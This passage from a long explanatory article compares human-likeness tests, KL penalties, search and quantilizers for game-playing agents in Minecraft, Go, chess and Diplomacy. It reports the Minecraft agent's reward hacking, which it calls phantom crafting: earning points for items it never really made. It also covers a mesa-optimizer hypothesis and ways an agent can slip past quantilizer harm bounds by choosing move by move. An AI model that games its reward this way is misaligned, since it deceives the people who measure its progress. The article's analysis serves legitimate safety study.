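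In both studies, judges also watched pairs of videos, some of which showed two agents and no person, and chose the more humanlike video. The resulting win rates can rank players within a survey but can't be carried over to another, because they depend on the opponents. The 2025 survey included clumsy agents that were easy to beat, and the best restricted agent won 71% of its comparisons, close to the humans' 74%. In the 2026 survey, restricted agents were compared only with one another and with people, and the same kind of agent won 48% while the humans won 71%.

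The share of trials in which judges picked the agent over a real person is easier to compare, though the tasks still differ.

| Study | Agent | Learned from human recordings? | Judges picked the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues | Hybrid | No | 16% |
| Devlin and colleagues | Symbolic | No | 23% |
| Milani and colleagues | Penalized for odd movement | No | 50% (median judge) |
| Guo and colleagues | Behavior cloning | Yes | 24% |
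| Guo and colleagues | RLPD | Yes | 24% |
| Guo and colleagues | RLPD restricted to human movements | Yes | 39% |
| Luqman and colleagues | RLPD with two lists of movements | Yes | 43% |

The agent that did best was not trained on human recordings. It also had the easiest task, since a walking character has fewer ways to look strange than a hand with 24 separately controlled movements.

Of these tests, only BASALT's included agents pretrained on web video. Newer agents trained on web gameplay or screen recordings, such as NitroGen and Standard Intelligence's computer-use agent, would be worth testing the same way, but human-likeness results for them are hard to find.

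### Why a humanlike agent can still surprise people

A high rating in any of these studies is weak evidence that people could predict the agent, partly because the clips are short. In *Navigates Like Me*, the videos of the two earlier agents averaged about 8 and 15 seconds. If an agent leaves familiar situations once every 50 seconds on average, as in the earlier example of compounding error, about 79% of its 12-second clips would contain no such departure.

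The choice of clips can also make an agent look more human than it usually does. Luqman and colleagues recorded 25 attempts by each agent at each task, ranked them by success and human-likeness, and drew the clips from the top five. The comparison between agents is fair because they did this for every agent, but someone working next to the robot would see all 25 attempts. The tests also used ordinary situations, such as a familiar game map or a door with a normal handle, where a copy of human behavior should do best.

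Even with a longer and fairer sample, recognizing behavior as human would differ from predicting it, because judges see the whole clip before they answer. Suppose a player reaches a fork where half of all people go left and half go right. Either choice would look human afterward, but a viewer guessing beforehand would be wrong half the time.

The judges' reasons also suggest that looking human is different from being predictable. They wrote mostly about how a character moved, and viewers can't tell much from a smooth walk about whether the character will rob the next village. Conversely, an agent that swings its camera around at every corner would fail a Turing test, but viewers would soon learn to expect the swings.

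### A direct test of anticipation

In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), viewers watched recorded games between two people. The video stopped at three points, and each time the viewer indicated where a player should move. Researchers could adapt this method to measure how well people anticipate players' moves by asking what the player will do instead of what it should do, and by including agents among the players.

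For Minecraft, the test might run as follows.

1. Record long sessions by ordinary players, a policy pretrained on human video, the same policy after reward training, and an agent trained on reward alone. All of them start from the same places.
2. Pause the videos at random moments and also at points where people make different choices, such as on reaching a village. Include some situations that are rare in the training recordings, such as a blocked path.
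3. At each pause, have viewers give a probability to each of several things the player might do in the next ten seconds.
4. Score each forecast by its squared error, and compare the errors for each agent with the errors for people in the same situations.

Suppose that 70% of human players walk past a village chest and 30% open it, and that viewers know this and so predict a 30% chance of opening. The average squared error of their predictions is 0.21 for people and for an agent that copies people faithfully. It is 0.49 for an agent that always opens the chest and 0.09 for one that always walks past, even though the agent that always walks past is less humanlike than the faithful copy. The test should therefore report both the agent's error and how it compares with the error for people.

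After making their forecasts, viewers should also rate how human each player looks. If the players rated most human weren't the ones viewers predicted best, that would show directly that looking human is a poor substitute for being predictable.

Collecting the forecasts would take a manageable amount of time. The BASALT judges spent 273 hours on their comparisons, which would be enough for about 16,000 forecasts at one minute each. Researchers could run a pilot with the BASALT videos, which already show two people and 15 agents attempting the same tasks.

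People may be able to predict an agent that copies humans because they already know how other people act. To test this, half the viewers could watch the agent play for an hour before making predictions, while the other half start without having seen it. If the idea is right, the newcomers should predict the agent about as well as they predict human players, and the viewers who watched first should do only a little better. If those viewers did much better, it would mean that people have to learn the agent's own habits, as they would with any unfamiliar machine.

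## The Minecraft agent after training for reward

Once their Minecraft agent could copy people, Baker and colleagues fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a fresh world. Proficient players usually need more than twenty minutes.

Making a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft takes many steps. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to dig stone, a stone pickaxe to dig iron ore, a furnace to smelt the ore into ingots, and an iron pickaxe to dig diamonds. The diamond pickaxe itself requires three diamonds and two sticks. After making the iron pickaxe, people often take more than 10,000 actions to find a single diamond. An agent that earned points only for the diamond pickaxe would almost never earn any, so Baker and colleagues gave points for the items along the way.

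| Stage | What earns points | Points for each entry |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 8 logs; 20 planks; 16 sticks; 11 blocks of cobblestone; a crafting table; a wooden pickaxe; a stone pickaxe; a furnace | 1 |
| Coal | 5 pieces of coal; 16 torches | 2 |
| Iron | 3 blocks of iron ore; 3 ingots; an iron pickaxe | 4 |
| Diamond | 3 diamonds; a diamond pickaxe | 8 |

Each item earns an equal share of the points for its kind, so a log earns 1/8 of a point and a diamond earns 8/3 points. Extra items earn nothing, except diamonds and diamond pickaxes, which have no limit.

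Baker and colleagues worked backward from the diamond pickaxe to estimate how much of each item a person might gather. They split the points for each item across that amount, so twenty planks together earn one point, the same as one crafting table. This stops the agent from piling up items that are easy to get.

The agent earns points for having items, whatever it does with them. Baker and colleagues included coal because it is good fuel, torches because they light tunnels and keep monsters away, and spare logs because players often run short. The trained agent rarely burned coal, collected the spare logs or placed torches, so anyone who expected it to light its tunnels as a careful player does would have been wrong. It did learn to burn its wooden pickaxe as fuel once it was ready for iron tools.

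Training took six days and about 1.4 million ten-minute games. That is roughly 233,000 hours of play, more than three times as much as in the human video. To save computing power, the training used a 248-million-parameter version of the agent, about half the size of the largest one.

### Where each starting point led

Baker and colleagues ran the reward training from several starting points.

| Starting point | Furthest items it learned to get | Reward per game |
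|---|---|---|
| Random network | Occasional sticks | Almost none |
| Policy pretrained on all the web video | Iron ore and furnaces | About 13 |
| The same policy after more cloning on early-game video | Diamond pickaxe | About 25 |
| The early-game policy, trained without a KL penalty | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables | Low |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games, compared with 57% for people who had the same goal. It also found diamonds more often, in almost 20% of games compared with 15%. But it completed the last step, making a diamond pickaxe, in only 2.5% of games, compared with 12% for people.

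About four in five of the people who found diamonds went on to make the pickaxe, but the agent did so in only about one in eight of the games in which it found diamonds. In most of those games, the agent may have found only one or two diamonds or run out of time. The scoring could also have contributed, because the agent earned as much from three more diamonds as from the pickaxe, whereas a person who wants the pickaxe mines diamonds in order to make it.

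Under the same scoring, the agent's reward depended heavily on which human examples it had copied. Extra cloning on the early-game video roughly doubled the reward it later reached. In a preliminary comparison with simpler scoring, Baker and colleagues also started from the policy that had copied contractors building houses. That policy could already make stone tools, and its reward rose faster at first, but the early-game policy overtook it after about 800,000 games.

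Each of these results comes from a single training run, because repeating them would have cost too much. The gaps between the rows of the table are probably too large to be due to chance, but the smaller difference between the early-game and house-building policies is less certain.

### Skills that disappear before they earn anything

The run without a KL penalty stopped improving after about 100,000 games and ended with the same four items that the early-game policy could get before reward training. Baker and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. All of a network's skills depend on the same adjustable numbers, so changing them to improve tree chopping can damage the ability to use a furnace.

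A lost skill is hard to recover when it becomes useful only late in the task. Pretraining included video of people smelting iron, but the pretrained policy never got far enough in its own games to smelt any. If early training on logs and planks erased what the agent had learned about pickaxes, it would no longer make one by chance, so it would never earn the points that could restore the skill.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) describe the same pattern more generally in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. An agent gets worse in situations it doesn't reach early in the new training, even if it handled them well before. In the dungeon game NetHack, they used standard methods for preserving old knowledge and raised the best score for a neural network from about 5,000 points to more than 10,000.

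The comparison in Minecraft wasn't perfectly matched, because the run without a penalty used a lower learning rate, meaning smaller changes at each step of training. But the difference favored that run, since Baker and colleagues had tried five learning rates for it and kept the best. At the rate they used elsewhere, the agent without a penalty didn't even learn to collect logs.

The KL penalty also affected how the agent explored. Reward training often includes a bonus for acting randomly, so that the agent tries new things before it has learned what earns reward. But random mouse and keyboard actions almost never produce even a log. Baker and colleagues replaced that bonus with the KL penalty, so that an agent that had not yet learned which actions earn reward would search for it by doing what people tend to do.

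### How strong the penalty was

Baker and colleagues give the penalty as

L = ρ KL(π_pt, π_θ),

where π_pt is the frozen pretrained policy, π_θ is the policy in training, and ρ sets the penalty's strength. A high ρ kept the agent from pursuing the reward properly, and a low one failed to protect its skills. They therefore started at 0.2 and multiplied ρ by 0.9995 after each iteration, or round, of training. They wanted the agent to be able to maximize its reward eventually, "regardless of how different its behavior has to be."

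They report roughly 4,000 iterations, which gives an estimated final penalty strength of 0.2 × 0.9995⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.027. But their training settings list 48 batches of 40 clips per iteration, with 128 frames per clip, or 245,760 frames. At that rate, the 16.8 billion frames of play would have taken about 68,000 iterations, and the penalty would have shrunk to almost nothing. They don't explain the mismatch. The stated count is more direct evidence, so the penalty probably ended at about a seventh of its original strength.

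On the same estimate, ρ was still about 0.17 after 100,000 games, the point at which the run without a penalty stalled. The penalty was therefore near full strength when the agent was most likely to forget, and much weaker by the time the agent was learning to mine diamonds.

### What the penalty allows

The pretrained policy comes first in the penalty's formula, though the surrounding text doesn't make the order clear. If that order is right, the penalty has the same weakness as the behavior cloning loss described in the opening section, because it increases only a little when the agent starts doing something people almost never do.

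Suppose that at a fork in a cave people go left half the time and right half the time, and that one time in a million they throw away their pickaxe. After training, the agent goes left 45% of the time, goes right 45% of the time and throws away its pickaxe 10% of the time. With the pretrained policy first, the divergence is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.000001 ln(0.000001/0.1) ≈ 0.11.

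The last term is tiny because the formula weights each act by how often people do it. With the trained policy first, the weight on the strange act is the agent's own 10%:

0.45 ln(0.45/0.5) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.000001) ≈ 1.06.

The result is ten times as large. The order has the opposite effect when the agent gives up a human habit.

| What the agent changes | Pretrained policy first | Trained policy first |
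|---|---|---|
| Starts doing a one-in-a-million act 10% of the time | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| Almost stops doing one of two equally common acts | 6.2 | 0.69 |

Putting the pretrained policy first in the divergence makes sense if the aim is to prevent forgetting, but it protects much less against behavior that no person would show. It also gives little weight to rare human habits. If people show some courtesy once in a thousand times in a given situation and the agent almost stops showing it, the divergence is only about 0.006, so training could remove the habit with almost no penalty.

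The difference grows when the strange act earns points. Suppose a fault in the scoring gives one point for throwing away the pickaxe and nothing for going left or right. For a single choice, we can work out which policy gets the most reward after subtracting the penalty. With the pretrained policy first, the best probability for each act is

π(a) = ρ p(a) / (λ − r(a)),

where p(a) is the pretrained probability, r(a) is the reward and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the starting strength of 0.2, the agent should throw away its pickaxe 80% of the time. With the trained policy first, the exponential rule from the opening section applies, and the agent should do it only about once in 6,700 times.

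However, the stricter order would have stopped helping as the penalty weakened. Once ρ fell below about 0.07, roughly halfway through the 4,000 iterations, the agent would do better to throw away its pickaxe most of the time under either order. These figures show that a penalty's strength matters as well as its direction, but they aren't forecasts for the Minecraft agent, because real training spreads rewards over thousands of actions and balances several losses.

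Two later Minecraft agents put the trained policy first in the KL divergence. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on the VPT contractors' recordings. During training, it practiced only in a learned simulation of Minecraft. The researchers chose this direction of the divergence to keep the agent within "the space of reasonable behaviors." That may matter more in a learned simulation, which could produce the wrong result when an agent does something no player did.

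*Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) used the same direction for an agent that has to find and interact with an object shown from another viewpoint. Reward training on 100,000 such tasks made the agent succeed about four times as often. Dreamer 4 also improved with reward training and obtained diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long games. A penalty on unfamiliar acts therefore doesn't prevent an agent from improving, at least on these tasks. Neither paper tested whether the agents stayed more humanlike.

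Research on language models suggests that what a network forgets doesn't depend only on the direction of the divergence it is trained to minimize. Ordinary fine-tuning on new examples minimizes a divergence whose first argument is the target behavior, which should preserve a wide range of behavior, but *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that it causes more forgetting than reward training. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that a model forgets more the further it moves from its original behavior on the new task, and that models that learn from their own outputs move less.

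Both papers compare ways of learning a new task rather than penalties for leaving an old policy, so they don't contradict the arithmetic above. But the Minecraft agent also learned from its own play, and it still stalled without such a penalty. Learning this way didn't protect skills it had not yet had a chance to use.

### Phantom crafting

The 2022 paper suggests that the broad pretrained policy got stuck at smelting iron because it was too unlikely to smelt an ingot even when it had everything it needed. Dharna and colleagues added another explanation in 2026, based on a previously unpublished account of the project.

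Minecraft has a recipe book that fills in the ingredients when a player clicks on an item. If the player clicks and then closes the inventory before the ingredients appear, the item can show up in the inventory without being crafted. The player loses no materials and can't use the item. The game doesn't record it as crafted, but the agent's reward function checked the inventory and gave the agent points for it.

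The agent learned to do this with crafting tables. This reward hacking earned it the point for a table but left it without a real one on which to make a wooden pickaxe, so it could not reach the larger rewards that came later. The researchers suspected that phantom crafting was the main reason reward training from the broad policy failed.

The two accounts don't fully agree. Dharna and colleagues write that the agent failed to learn even what it needed to make a pickaxe. The 2022 paper reports that it learned to get iron ore, which normally takes a real stone pickaxe, and its appendix of additional results on reward training doesn't mention phantom items. They may be describing different runs or different stages of one run. The agent may also have later made phantom furnaces, which would earn a point but smelt nothing. That would match the published failure exactly, but neither account proposes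 it, and nobody has published how often the agent made phantom items of any kind.

Phantom crafting didn't occur when training began from the early-game policy. The researchers attribute this to the policy's training on many examples of people making tables and tools properly, which made it more likely to craft a real table and discover what it led to. Once an agent can reach iron and diamonds, a phantom table gains it one point but loses it many more. The human examples helped by making legitimate play easy to find, not by teaching the agent to avoid the shortcut for its own sake.

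A stricter KL penalty might not have prevented the problem either. Throwing away a pickaxe at a fork is a strange act, but phantom crafting is just a click and a keypress that players make all the time, done with odd timing. Suppose people who click on a recipe close the inventory immediately 1% of the time, and the agent does so 99% of the time. The KL divergence for that one action is 4.5 in either direction. Averaged over the 12,000 actions in a game, it is less than 0.0004 per action.

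A viewer could also easily miss that the agent never puts the table down. For a few seconds, the agent looks like a player in a hurry who opens the inventory, clicks on something and moves on. The short clips in most human-likeness tests would probably end too soon to show this.

### One plan wherever it starts

Reward training made the agent easier to predict in at least one way. *GROOT* (2023), which introduces an agent that takes its instructions from video clips, compares several versions of VPT and reports that the reward-trained one starts by looking for trees and preparing to mine diamonds wherever it is placed. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of the agent's inner workings, also calls its behavior "very consistent."

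This predictability comes from knowing the agent's rewards rather than from knowing people. Someone who has read the table of points would expect the agent to go for trees first and then a mine, and would usually be right. Watching many human players would instead lead them to expect a newcomer to a world to explore, hunt, build a hut or follow a river.

Knowing the reward helps less in predicting the details of the agent's behavior. An observer who had read the table might guess that the agent would collect coal, but probably not that it would burn its pickaxe. Nothing in the table suggests phantom crafting, because its designers did not know that the game allowed it.

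The agent also became less versatile. *GROOT* found that the early-game policy was worse at exploration tasks after reward training than before it. One reason to expect this is that Baker and colleagues discounted future reward by 0.1% per action, so a ten-second detour (200 actions) reduces the value of all later reward by about 18%. Picking flowers for dye, one of the better signs of human habit in the pretrained policy, is such a detour and earns no points.

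Baker and colleagues charted only the items that earn points for the reward-trained agent, so it isn't known whether the agent stopped making dyes. The weights are public, so anyone could let the versions from before and after reward training play for an hour, then count the flowers and village visits and measure the time spent standing still. This would show which human habits remain after reward training, and would take very little compute compared with the training.

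Some habits survived, including ones that helped. The quickest way to earn points for cobblestone is to dig straight down after making the wooden pickaxe and leave the crafting table behind. This makes the stone pickaxe harder to get, because the agent then needs another table. The trained agent returned to tables it had placed. People do this too, but it also helps the agent earn points, so the agent could have kept the habit from human video or learned it from the reward.

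### New rewards that didn't change old behavior

For a small project, students tried to give released VPT models new goals, with mixed success. In one experiment, they trained an agent in five phases to make an iron sword, rewarding different materials in each phase. The agent either kept to its old behavior or began to wander at random, and made no real progress toward the sword. Changing the learning rate and the KL penalty over several orders of magnitude didn't help.

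The students suggest that the agent contained a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the goal of its training. In their view, the agent resisted the new rewards because it was still pursuing a goal from its earlier training, which was to imitate its earlier behavior.

A simpler explanation for their results is that the agent may have practiced too little to change the habits it learned from 70,000 hours of video. Each phase lasted 10,000 ticks, which is a little over eight minutes of play at Minecraft's 20 ticks a second. Even if all ten copies of the game ran for that long in all five phases, the agent practiced for about seven hours. Baker and colleagues' agent practiced more than 30,000 times as long.

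The penalties may have made things worse. The students subtracted 0.1 points for every tick and 50 points for dying, so the agent lost as many points by staying alive for 25 seconds as by dying. If death ended the game, an agent that couldn't yet earn points for materials would have scored best by dying quickly. This seems to contradict the students' claim that their scoring gave the agent no incentive to do anything but the intended task.

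Baker and colleagues had already seen both of the students' outcomes when they adjusted their own penalty. The agent couldn't pursue the new reward when the penalty was strong, and it lost its skills when the penalty was weak. This trade-off would make an agent "cling" to old behavior under a strong penalty and wander under a weak one, whether or not it has any goal. The wandering is evidence against a mesa-optimizer, because a network still searching for ways to reach its old goal shouldn't drift aimlessly.

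Another of the students' experiments counts against the idea. They began with the agent trained to make diamond pickaxes and rewarded it for staying alive and reaching new places. They report that it learned to explore, avoid monsters and behave differently at night. They didn't evaluate it thoroughly, but if the report is right, a new reward that was easier to find could override the old training.

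A better test for a mesa-optimizer would block the agent's usual route to its supposed goal. For example, researchers could put the reward-trained agent in a world without trees and leave logs in a chest nearby. An agent searching for ways to get wood should learn to open the chest, or at least open it more often than chests that hold nothing useful. An agent acting out of habit would keep looking for trees. As another check, researchers could give the agent an iron pickaxe at the start, so that it no longer needed wood for tools.

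In a third experiment, the students rewarded the agent for collecting items but not for staying alive, to see whether it would learn to survive in order to collect more. It gathered materials well but kept starving or dying at night, even though the pretrained policy had hunted, eaten and fought zombies after dark.

The length of the games in the earlier reward training may explain the loss. A new Minecraft world normally starts at dawn, and daytime lasts 12,000 ticks, or ten minutes, the same as one of Baker and colleagues' games. Their agent could have played 1.4 million games without seeing a night. Wołczyk and colleagues' results suggest that it would forget how to handle situations it never reached, and a penalty on its behavior during the day would do little to prevent that. The extra cloning on early-game video could also have weakened its nighttime habits. Running the original policy,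 the early-game policy and the reward-trained agent through the same nights would show at which stage the agent lost them.

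## Keeping an agent humanlike as it surpasses human players

The Minecraft agent's scoring was flawed, so that case can't show whether skill alone makes an agent less humanlike. Board and strategy games are a cleaner test because the reward is winning, programs have long beaten the best human players at chess and Go, and websites keep records of many millions of human games.

The agents in this section learned from those written records or from playing against themselves, not from video. A record gives every move exactly, so nobody had to guess which key a player pressed. It leaves out bodily movement, so an agent here is humanlike if it chooses the moves that people choose.

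### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one at Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory.

AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how an earlier, similar version was trained. A network learned from 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict an expert's next move. It predicted 57.0% of moves correctly, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other groups. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. A third network learned to estimate who would win from a given position.

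To choose a move, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, and the original human copy suggested which ones to examine. Suggestions from the stronger, self-trained network worked less well, presumably because people consider a wider variety of promising moves. At each step the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c P(a) / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, P(a) is the probability that the human copy gives it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is the same for every move.

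Suppose people play one move half the time and another once in 10,000 times. After the search has tried the common move 5,000 times, the second term is as large for the rare move, which is still untried, as for the common one. From then on, the estimated results matter more than what people usually do. Human habits determined which moves AlphaGo searched first, but their influence faded during each search, much as the penalty on the Minecraft agent faded during training.

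In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move put a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who led the work, recalled in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

Google gave the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win, so a move with those odds doesn't prove that the player is a machine. But AlphaGo's move does show that training it to copy people first, and using the copy at every move, didn't limit it to moves that people would expect.

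### Human patterns found and then dropped

AlphaGo Zero, a later version, started from random play and trained only against itself, without any human games (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

AlphaGo Zero found many things that people already knew. Go players learn standard sequences for the corners of the board, called joseki, and the paper shows five of them appearing during training. After 47 hours, the sequence AlphaGo Zero played most often was also common among professionals. Later it preferred a variation that people hadn't known. Silver said in the interview that the program eventually found all the joseki that humans play and then discarded some of them.

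AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, so the joseki (standard corner sequences) it found must follow from the game itself. Hunting and making planks may follow from Minecraft in the same way. An agent can therefore become more skilled and more humanlike together for a while, as long as people's habits are good ones, but it becomes less humanlike when it finds a better way to play.

To compare the two routes more directly, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It reached 60.4% accuracy and predicted human moves better than the self-trained network did, but the self-trained player was beating it within a day of training.

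Silver said that professionals study AlphaGo Zero's joseki (standard corner sequences) and now play them in top competitions. An agent can therefore become easier to predict as people learn from it, but this took a community of experts who had its games to study. Someone meeting an unfamiliar household robot won't have had that preparation.

### Predicting the human move

The chess program Maia is designed instead to play the move a person would play. CSSLab (2020), a research group at the University of Toronto, trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from the website Lichess by players in one rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means the stronger player should score about 75%.

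Before Maia, the usual way to give people a beatable opponent was to weaken a strong engine. A weakened engine loses more often, but it doesn't play like a person. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, matched 33–41% of Lichess players' moves, according to *Aligning superhuman AI with human behaviour* (2020), a summary of the original Maia research. In Microsoft's *The human side of AI for chess*, the worst of the Stockfish versions that looked only a few moves ahead matched about 35%.

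Later models have done better. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 Lichess positions.

| Model | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

These numbers can't get close to 100% because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, even the same amateur won't always make the same move in the same position. They are also a poor measure of style. When *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) retrained Maia-2 on the games of particular players, its average accuracy rose by only 0.5%, which the paper treats as a limitation of the measure.

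Monroe and colleagues also used the Maia-3 design in Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine, and raised its rating by more than 100 Elo points. They conclude that human compatibility and performance need not be opposing goals. But the engine and Maia-3 are separate networks trained on different games. Their results show that one design can learn either to play like a human or to play at a superhuman level, but not whether a single agent can do both at once.

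Pure copying also fails to keep up with strong players. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the weakest Maia models seem to play better than the people they copy when they always choose the most likely move, because individual players' odd mistakes average out. The strongest Maia model falls hundreds of rating points short of its players. Strong players calculate ahead, and a network that chooses moves without doing so has trouble reproducing the moves they find.

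*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) found the same gap among the strongest players. Its program takes the 16 moves to which Maia-3 assigns the highest probabilities, scores them with Stockfish, and adjusts the probabilities with a small network. For players rated above 3000 in fast games, this raised accuracy in predicting human moves from 60.1% to 66.1%. For those rated between 2500 and 2800, it made almost no difference. The biggest gains came in positions where Maia-3's first choice was a tactical mistake that the human avoided.

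Within the range of human skill, information about good moves helps predict what people will play, and it helps most with the best players. Above that range, there are no human games to compare with. Even near the top, the records need filtering, because engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied between 76% and 98% of the data above a rating of 3000 before Carlson removed them.

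### Search with a pull toward human play

Jacob and colleagues asked whether one agent could both play better than a model trained to imitate humans and predict human moves more accurately. They added a small amount of AlphaGo-style search to Maia, a chess model trained on human games, with 50 simulated continuations per move. They varied how strongly the search favored moves to which Maia assigned high probability. They did the same in Go with a network trained on professional games.

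| Human copy | Moves matched without search | With the best setting | With the weakest human pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia, 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia, 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The answer was yes in both games. Some settings beat the copy alone in more than 90% of games and also matched more human moves than it did. This is probably because people plan, so an agent that plans a little models them better. The improvement was largest for strong players, who presumably plan more.

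But the last column shows that when the pull toward human play is too weak, accuracy falls below that of the plain copy. The drop is largest for weaker players, who often miss what the search finds. None of these agents was superhuman, and Jacob and colleagues tested them against the original copies, not against people.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) tested a program called Allie against people. Allie learned moves, thinking times and resignations from 91 million human games. One version searches longer in positions where it predicts that a person would think longer. Different versions of Allie and a Maia baseline played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The version with this flexible search came within 49 Elo points of its opponents' strength on average, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 57%. It also roughly matched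 opponents rated 2500, around grandmaster level. This is good evidence that search can bring a program that imitates people up to the level of very strong players, but the aim was to match opponents, so it doesn't show what happens when a program surpasses them.

### Diplomacy, where other players matter

A chess program can win without its opponent understanding it, but players in the board game Diplomacy sometimes need to predict what others will do. Seven players command armies and fleets, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. One player's units can support another's attack, and the attack may fail if the partner does something unexpected. Jacob and colleagues used the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk and have to infer one another's intentions from the moves.

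For this game they introduced an algorithm called piKL-hedge, usually shortened to piKL. It gives each player i the objective

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ KL(πᵢ‖τᵢ),

where πᵢ is the player's own policy, π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's, uᵢ is the expected game reward, and τᵢ is a policy trained on human games. The number λ sets the strength of the pull toward human play. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy is

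πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) exp[uᵢ(a)/λ],

which is the exponential rule from the opening section.

Suppose human players choose one set of orders half the time and another one time in 10,000. The agent will play the rare orders as often as the common ones only if their expected reward is higher by λ ln 5,000, or about 8.5λ. If rewards run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a complete win, the rare orders must be worth 0.85 more when λ = 0.1, which will almost never happen. When λ = 0.001, an advantage of about 0.0085 is enough.

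When Jacob and colleagues set λ to 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the human copy did and scored 1.4 times as much. When they set λ to 0.001, it scored about 5% more than agents that searched without any pull toward human play, and predicted human orders about 6% better. So in Diplomacy, unlike in chess and Go, the method made the copy stronger without clearly making it a better predictor.

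Even the agents with unrestricted search chose among at most 30 sets of orders per player, all drawn from the human copy. Each option was something a person might do, yet always looking for the most rewarding one made the agents noticeably worse at predicting people. The shortlist may explain why Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty mattered little. Their chess search in effect put the human policy first in the KL divergence, while piKL puts it second. The order mattered a great deal in the example of the thrown-away pickaxe, but a shortlist drawn from human play would rarely include such an act.

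Reward training without this pull did much worse. Two earlier agents trained by self-play predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders. Jacob and colleagues also cite earlier work in which cooperation between the agents broke down when reward training began from a copy of human play.

In games among a mixed pool of eight agents, piKL with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% of the score, against 31.3% for a similar agent that wasn't pulled toward human play and 7.9% for one that only imitated human players. The gap between the first two is only about 1.6 standard errors. The experiment shows that an agent can act somewhat like people without scoring lower. The larger limitation is that every player was a program, so the games didn't test whether human partners could tell what the agent was trying to do.

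### Choosing from the best 1% of human plans

A quantilizer limits an agent more simply. It ranks the actions a person might take by expected reward, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random. Cohen and colleagues describe quantilization as closely related to the KL penalty and trace it to Taylor's 2016 work.

Its appeal is a guarantee that takes only a few lines to prove.

1. Let p(a) be the probability that a person would carry out plan a. Rank all plans from highest to lowest expected reward.
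2. Take plans from the top until their human probabilities add up to q. If the last plan would go over, count only the part that fits.
3. Choose among them in proportion to their human probabilities. These add up to q, so dividing by q turns them into a proper set of probabilities. A plan's new probability π(a) is p(a)/q if it is in the top group and zero if it isn't, with a smaller value for a plan that only partly fits.
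4. So π(a) is never more than p(a)/q.
5. Let h(a) be the harm that plan a does, which can't be negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is Σ π(a)h(a), which is at most (1/q) Σ p(a)h(a), or 1/q times the expected harm from a person.

With q = 0.01, the agent's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the human copy. This limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful and the reward is badly designed. A developer could approximate such an agent by sampling 100 plans from the human copy and carrying out the one with the highest expected reward. Each plan would have 100 chances to be drawn, so the same limit would apply.

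Whether a hundredfold increase is acceptable depends on how often people do the harmful thing. If one plan in 100,000 involves wrecking another player's house, the quantilizer will choose such a plan at most one time in 1,000. If one plan in 50 does, the bound is above 100% and sets no limit. If those plans also earn the most reward, they fill the whole top 1%, and the agent wrecks a house every time.

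The guarantee also limits skill. Move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would play it at most 1% of the time, even if it ranked the move best on the board. To play it at least half the time, the quantilizer would need a q of 0.0002 or less, and expected harm could then rise 5,000-fold.

An agent can get around this by choosing each move separately. It might always play a strong move that one person in 100 would find, and so could beat anyone, though no single move would look very strange. The limits multiply across moves, so after two moves at q = 0.01 a harmful pair can be 10,000 times as likely as it was for people, and after forty moves the guarantee is useless. The guarantee is useful when the method is applied to whole games, and the agent then plays roughly as well as the best of 100 human attempts.

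If an agent chooses the best of the moves a person might make, its play can be superhuman and still humanlike move by move, yet hard to anticipate. An observer could list the moves a person might make, but would need to know which was best to predict the agent's choice.

### Staying close to a copy that is wrong

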